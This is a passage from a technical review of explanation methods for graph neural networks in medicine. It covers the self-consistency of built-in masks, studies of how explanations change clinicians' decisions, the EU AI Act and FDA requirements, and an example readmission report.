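STORE uses a surrogate model to reduce the mismatch between masked inputs and the training data. Self-interpretable GNNs are designed to remove this mismatch by producing a mask as part of every prediction. One part of the network scores the links, and another predicts from the graph weighted by those scores. Designs differ mainly in how they limit the mask. Some use attention weights with no limit, some penalise the mask's size, some limit how much information it can carry, and others train the model to treat the unselected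 links as irrelevant.

A hospital would have to build a new model to use a self-explainable GNN, and the explanations still wouldn't be guaranteed to be faithful. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in several such models and in the measures used to judge them.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026) examines a more specific failure, in which a model given the weighted subgraph it had just selected could select different links. This happened in all four designs tested, mostly among links outside the known correct explanation.

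The direct cause is message passing, because the model scores a link from the representations of its two end nodes, which depend on messages from other nodes. Suppose a model gives the Ana–Ben link a score of 0.2 and the Ben–Carl link 0.9. After one round of message passing, the values of Ana and Ben are 1.5 and 2.25 on the original graph, but 0.7 and 1.95 on the graph weighted by these scores. The model therefore scores the Ana–Ben link from different numbers, even though the model's own weights haven't changed.

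The researchers propose that some links' scores change more than others because the model learns a firm positive or negative signal for only some links, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. In support of this, an unimportant link's score tended to change more when the scores around it changed more. With a very strong size penalty, important links became sensitive too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. These results fit the hypothesis, but the researchers didn't observe the signals directly.

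Their correction, called Self-Denoising, runs the model once more on the weighted graph and lowers the scores that changed. With $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ for a link's scores in the two passes, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m=\max\Big(0,\ \big(1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|\big)\,m^{(1)}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta=1$, a link that goes from 0.90 to 0.40 ends up with 0.45, while one that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 keeps 0.69 and now ranks higher.

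The extra pass adds only 4–6% more computation. In the main experiments, it made explanations more plausible, measured by agreement with the known explanations, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points of AUROC. Its effect on faithfulness was mixed, and the fidelity error rose from 0.37% to 1.22% for the attention model on Mutagenicity.

The original prediction came from the uncorrected mask, so the corrected mask is a post-hoc explanation unless the hospital reruns the prediction with it. The researchers sometimes retrained the final classifier to suit the corrected masks, which improved accuracy but changed the model.

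Explanation Ensemble, an earlier correction, compares masks from several independently trained models. With five models, it requires about 400% more computation. Combining it with Self-Denoising worked better than using it alone, but the resulting explanation describes what several models have in common, and a hospital may use only one of them.

Even a perfectly repeatable built-in mask can be unfaithful. The part of the network that selects links receives the whole input, so it can encode the answer in its choice of links. For example, it might keep a patient's link to Ana when troponin is high and the link to Carl when it is low. The part that makes the prediction could then predict the outcome from which link remained. The explanation would show a neighbour, although the prediction depended on troponin. The May 2026 study cites Azzolin and colleagues, who found that pushing too hard for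 small masks can produce unfaithful explanations. Built-in masks therefore need the same removal, retention and random-control tests as GNNExplainer's.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Main cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs raised or lowered this patient's risk? | Integrated Gradients | About 50 gradient calculations | Whether a second baseline changes the signs |
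| Which findings do several explainers share? | Consensus ranking | Running every explainer | Whether they share a baseline |
| Which neighbours mattered, for thousands of patients? | PGExplainer | Training one extra network | Whether new seeds give the same links |
| Which short list is enough to keep the prediction? | *Zorro* | Seconds per patient | Whether other lists work equally well |
| What would have to change for a different prediction? | Counterfactual search | One search per patient, which may fail | Whether the changed patient is realistic |
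| How much did the X-ray contribute as a whole? | Shapley values over modalities | Four outputs for two modalities, more with sampled replacements | The interaction and a second baseline |
| Can a new model produce an explanation with each prediction? | Self-interpretable GNN | Building and validating a new model | Fidelity, and a rerun on the selected subgraph |

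## Presenting importance scores to clinicians

An explanation can pass every technical test and still lead a doctor to a worse decision. The quality of the decision depends heavily on what the doctor does when the model is wrong, but researchers have measured that far less often than whether doctors like explanations.

### Effects on decisions

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI advice. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

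Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how often the AI was right. Suppose an explanation makes doctors accept yes-or-no advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right for 80 of 100 patients, the doctors gain eight correct decisions and lose two. If it is right for 50, they gain five and lose five. Explanations would appear to help in the first case, although the doctors got no better at telling good advice from bad. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", accepting advice only when it deserves acceptance.

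*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of medical images. The table counts only studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed, no or negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
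| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The 23 positive results for diagnosis probably overstate what explanations contribute. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The prediction added 5.2 points, and the further 0.8 points with the explanation were not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the evidence at high risk of bias.

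Some other results are discouraging. In one study, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps during real shifts, they didn't change their diagnoses.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known trial, a study of 457 hospital clinicians that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps. Half of the predictions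 came from models deliberately biased, for example, to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

| Condition | Change from the 73.0% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to bias, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore found no clear evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. The model's error should have been easy to catch, because some of the heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs. A high mask score on an unnamed image feature would give a doctor much less information for catching an error.

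### Studies with graph explanations

None of the 33 explanation methods that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed was designed for graphs. There appears to be no trial of how GNNExplainer masks affect decisions about patients, and the closest work is two small studies.

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, used a patient graph to classify people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or Alzheimer's disease. The data included brain scans, cognitive tests and biomarkers. Their method measures how the output changes when they alter a feature, a group of features or all the links to one class of patients, rather than learning a mask.

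Eleven experts diagnosed five cases and then saw the model's prediction and explanation for each. In 71% of the 55 responses, they judged both the prediction and the reasons correct. But the model was right in all five cases, so the study can't show whether the explanations help experts catch the model's mistakes.

The experts seem to have judged the model mostly by whether it agreed with them. They misdiagnosed 12 cases and then rejected the model's correct prediction in eight of them, which account for essentially all of the rejections. One expert objected, "It is MCI because the gender is male?", a reasonable question given how heavily the model relied on demographics. The median rating was 8 out of 10 for understanding how the system reached a decision, but only 5 for trusting it.

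The experts then guessed which data the model would use for five new cases. In four of these, brain scans counted against the model's prediction, but the experts assumed that scans supported it in five of the six guesses that mentioned them. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers will assume a direction if the display doesn't show one. GNNExplainer's scores are unsigned, so they don't show direction.

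The other study, *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, did use a learned edge mask. It presents TxGNN, which predicts whether an existing drug could treat another disease. TxGNN's explainer adapts GraphMask, a method that trains small networks to decide which links to drop. The display shows the remaining links as paths from the disease to the drug, a format that users had preferred in an earlier comparison.

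Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, some with these paths and some with only a confidence score. With the paths, accuracy rose by 46% and confidence by 49%, but participants took longer to decide. Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so someone who agreed with all of them would have been 75% accurate. Some of the gain could therefore come from participants agreeing with the model more often, and we can't tell from overall accuracy how much came from better judgement.

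The result may also not transfer to patient graphs, where a link shows only that two patients met a similarity rule. Links in TxGNN's graph instead represent medical knowledge that an expert can look up, such as a drug acting on a protein.

### The argument over explanations in medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue against relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients. They think current methods are unlikely to build trust, show the model's reasoning or reduce bias at that level, as people hope. They instead recommend thorough validation, both on a hospital's own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* raises a similar objection to legal requirements. For a black-box model, a duty to explain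 currently means adding a post-hoc method, with its weaknesses.

This objection applies strongly to masks, because GNNExplainer produces a list of important features for wrong predictions too. Validation at least measures how often the model is right, but it can miss a shortcut that also works in the test data, such as recognising portable X-ray machines.

Defenders of explanations mostly recommend them for purposes other than judging whether a recommendation is correct. *Clinical deployment environments* accepts that explanations can't settle that question, but recommends them to developers for fixing models, hospitals for managing risk and auditors for checking systems. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also grant that some of the criticisms are valid, while defending explanations in clinical AI.

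The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. A developer who sees a suspicious score can swap the X-rays, retrain the model and look at a thousand other patients, but a doctor with five minutes for one patient has to accept the score more or less as given.

These papers conflict most over trust. Johnson and colleagues write that clinicians will find an explanation trustworthy only if it fits the clinical context and the medical literature. This standard rewards plausibility, so clinicians would trust a faulty model that listed familiar risk factors and reject a sound one that had picked up something unfamiliar. *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* notes that a model can be accurate even when its explanation isn't plausible. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause, and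 that some would rather have a well-validated tool than a full account of how it works.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately (Article 13). The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (Article 14). *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the Act more broadly than the adopted text supports, as requiring every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

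Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. It covers uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include emergency triage but not medical devices in general. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

A mask score such as "Creatinine: 0.73" would not meet any of these duties on its own. It doesn't help a doctor interpret a 38% risk, describe the model's accuracy or tell a patient what part the model played in a decision. It could be included in broader documentation that also explains how to read it.

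Nerini and colleagues are more optimistic, stating that their software meets the Act's transparency requirements by turning the top-ranked features and links into sentences. In their example, the explanation is that a bank refused a loan "primarily due to" a high debt ratio, with an importance of 0.73, although the applicant's credit history was positive. If the scores came from GNNExplainer, the template would add a cause and a direction that the mask doesn't contain, so the sentences wouldn't make the scores easier to interpret correctly.

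The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The 2024 text places medical devices in this second group.

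In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software. According to the University of Michigan article, FDA guidance calls for developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The transparency principles that the FDA published in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators are less strict, calling for information about the logic when it is available.

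Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a model that analyses X-rays would still be a device however good its explanations were.

### A report for one patient

Suppose a hospital model combines health records, X-rays and a patient graph, and estimates that a 67-year-old patient has a 38% risk of readmission within 30 days. The analyst explains the 38% risk rather than the predicted class, "no readmission".

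The report should first show whether the model is well calibrated, for example whether about 38% of the patients given a 38% risk are readmitted. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged.

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 38% risk of readmission within 30 days. The hospital average is 18%. |
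| Calibration | Of 500 earlier patients with predicted risks between 33% and 43%, 185 (37%) came back. |
| Evidence by source | The predicted risk falls to 21% with other patients' records in place of this patient's, to 36% with other patients' X-rays, and to 37% without the links to similar patients. |
| Main findings | Heart failure, two admissions in the past year, and abnormal kidney tests (creatinine or urea). Each raised the predicted risk. |
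| Agreement across 10 runs | Heart failure appeared in all 10 runs and the earlier admissions in 9. Creatinine appeared in 6 and urea in the other 4. The runs disagreed about which similar patients mattered, so this report names none. |
| Comparison with chance | Without these findings, the predicted risk falls to 24%. Without the same number of random entries from the record, it usually stays between 33% and 39%. |
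| Limits | These results describe how the model arrived at 38%. They do not show why this patient might come back, or whether treating any of the findings would prevent it. |

This is too much to read on a busy ward. Since the breast cancer study found that more detail made diagnosis worse, the first screen could show only the prediction, the calibration, the main findings and the limits. The other rows could open with one click.

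The same runs could also produce this:

> HIGH RISK. This patient is likely to be readmitted because of heart failure (importance 0.73), raised creatinine (0.71) and X-ray findings (70 of the top 100 features). The most similar patient also had heart failure and was readmitted. Improving kidney function may reduce the risk. Explanation stability: 96%.

The explanation could mislead a clinician even if every number in it is accurate. A patient with a 38% risk will probably not be readmitted. The two importance scores are close to the highest that the default settings usually allow, so they don't measure how much either finding contributed. In four of the ten runs, urea would have appeared instead of creatinine.

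If the model has the same mix of inputs as Tang and colleagues' model, the number of X-ray features is about what chance would give. Replacing the X-rays changed the predicted risk by only two points. The readmission of the "most similar patient" was not an input to this prediction, and another run might have chosen a different patient. The advice about kidney function treats a correlation as a cause. Feature masks can reach a stability of 96% before any training.

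Doctors might well prefer the misleading version because it is shorter and worded more confidently, so a hospital should test both versions rather than ask doctors which they like. It could show each version to different doctors, using past cases with known outcomes and some predictions from a deliberately biased model, as Jabbour and colleagues did. It should then count how often the doctors accept sound predictions and biased ones. If a display raises acceptance of sound predictions from 70% to 80% and of biased ones from 40% to 50%, it has only made doctors more trusting. If acceptance of biased predictions instead falls to 30%, the display is helping doctors recognise them.
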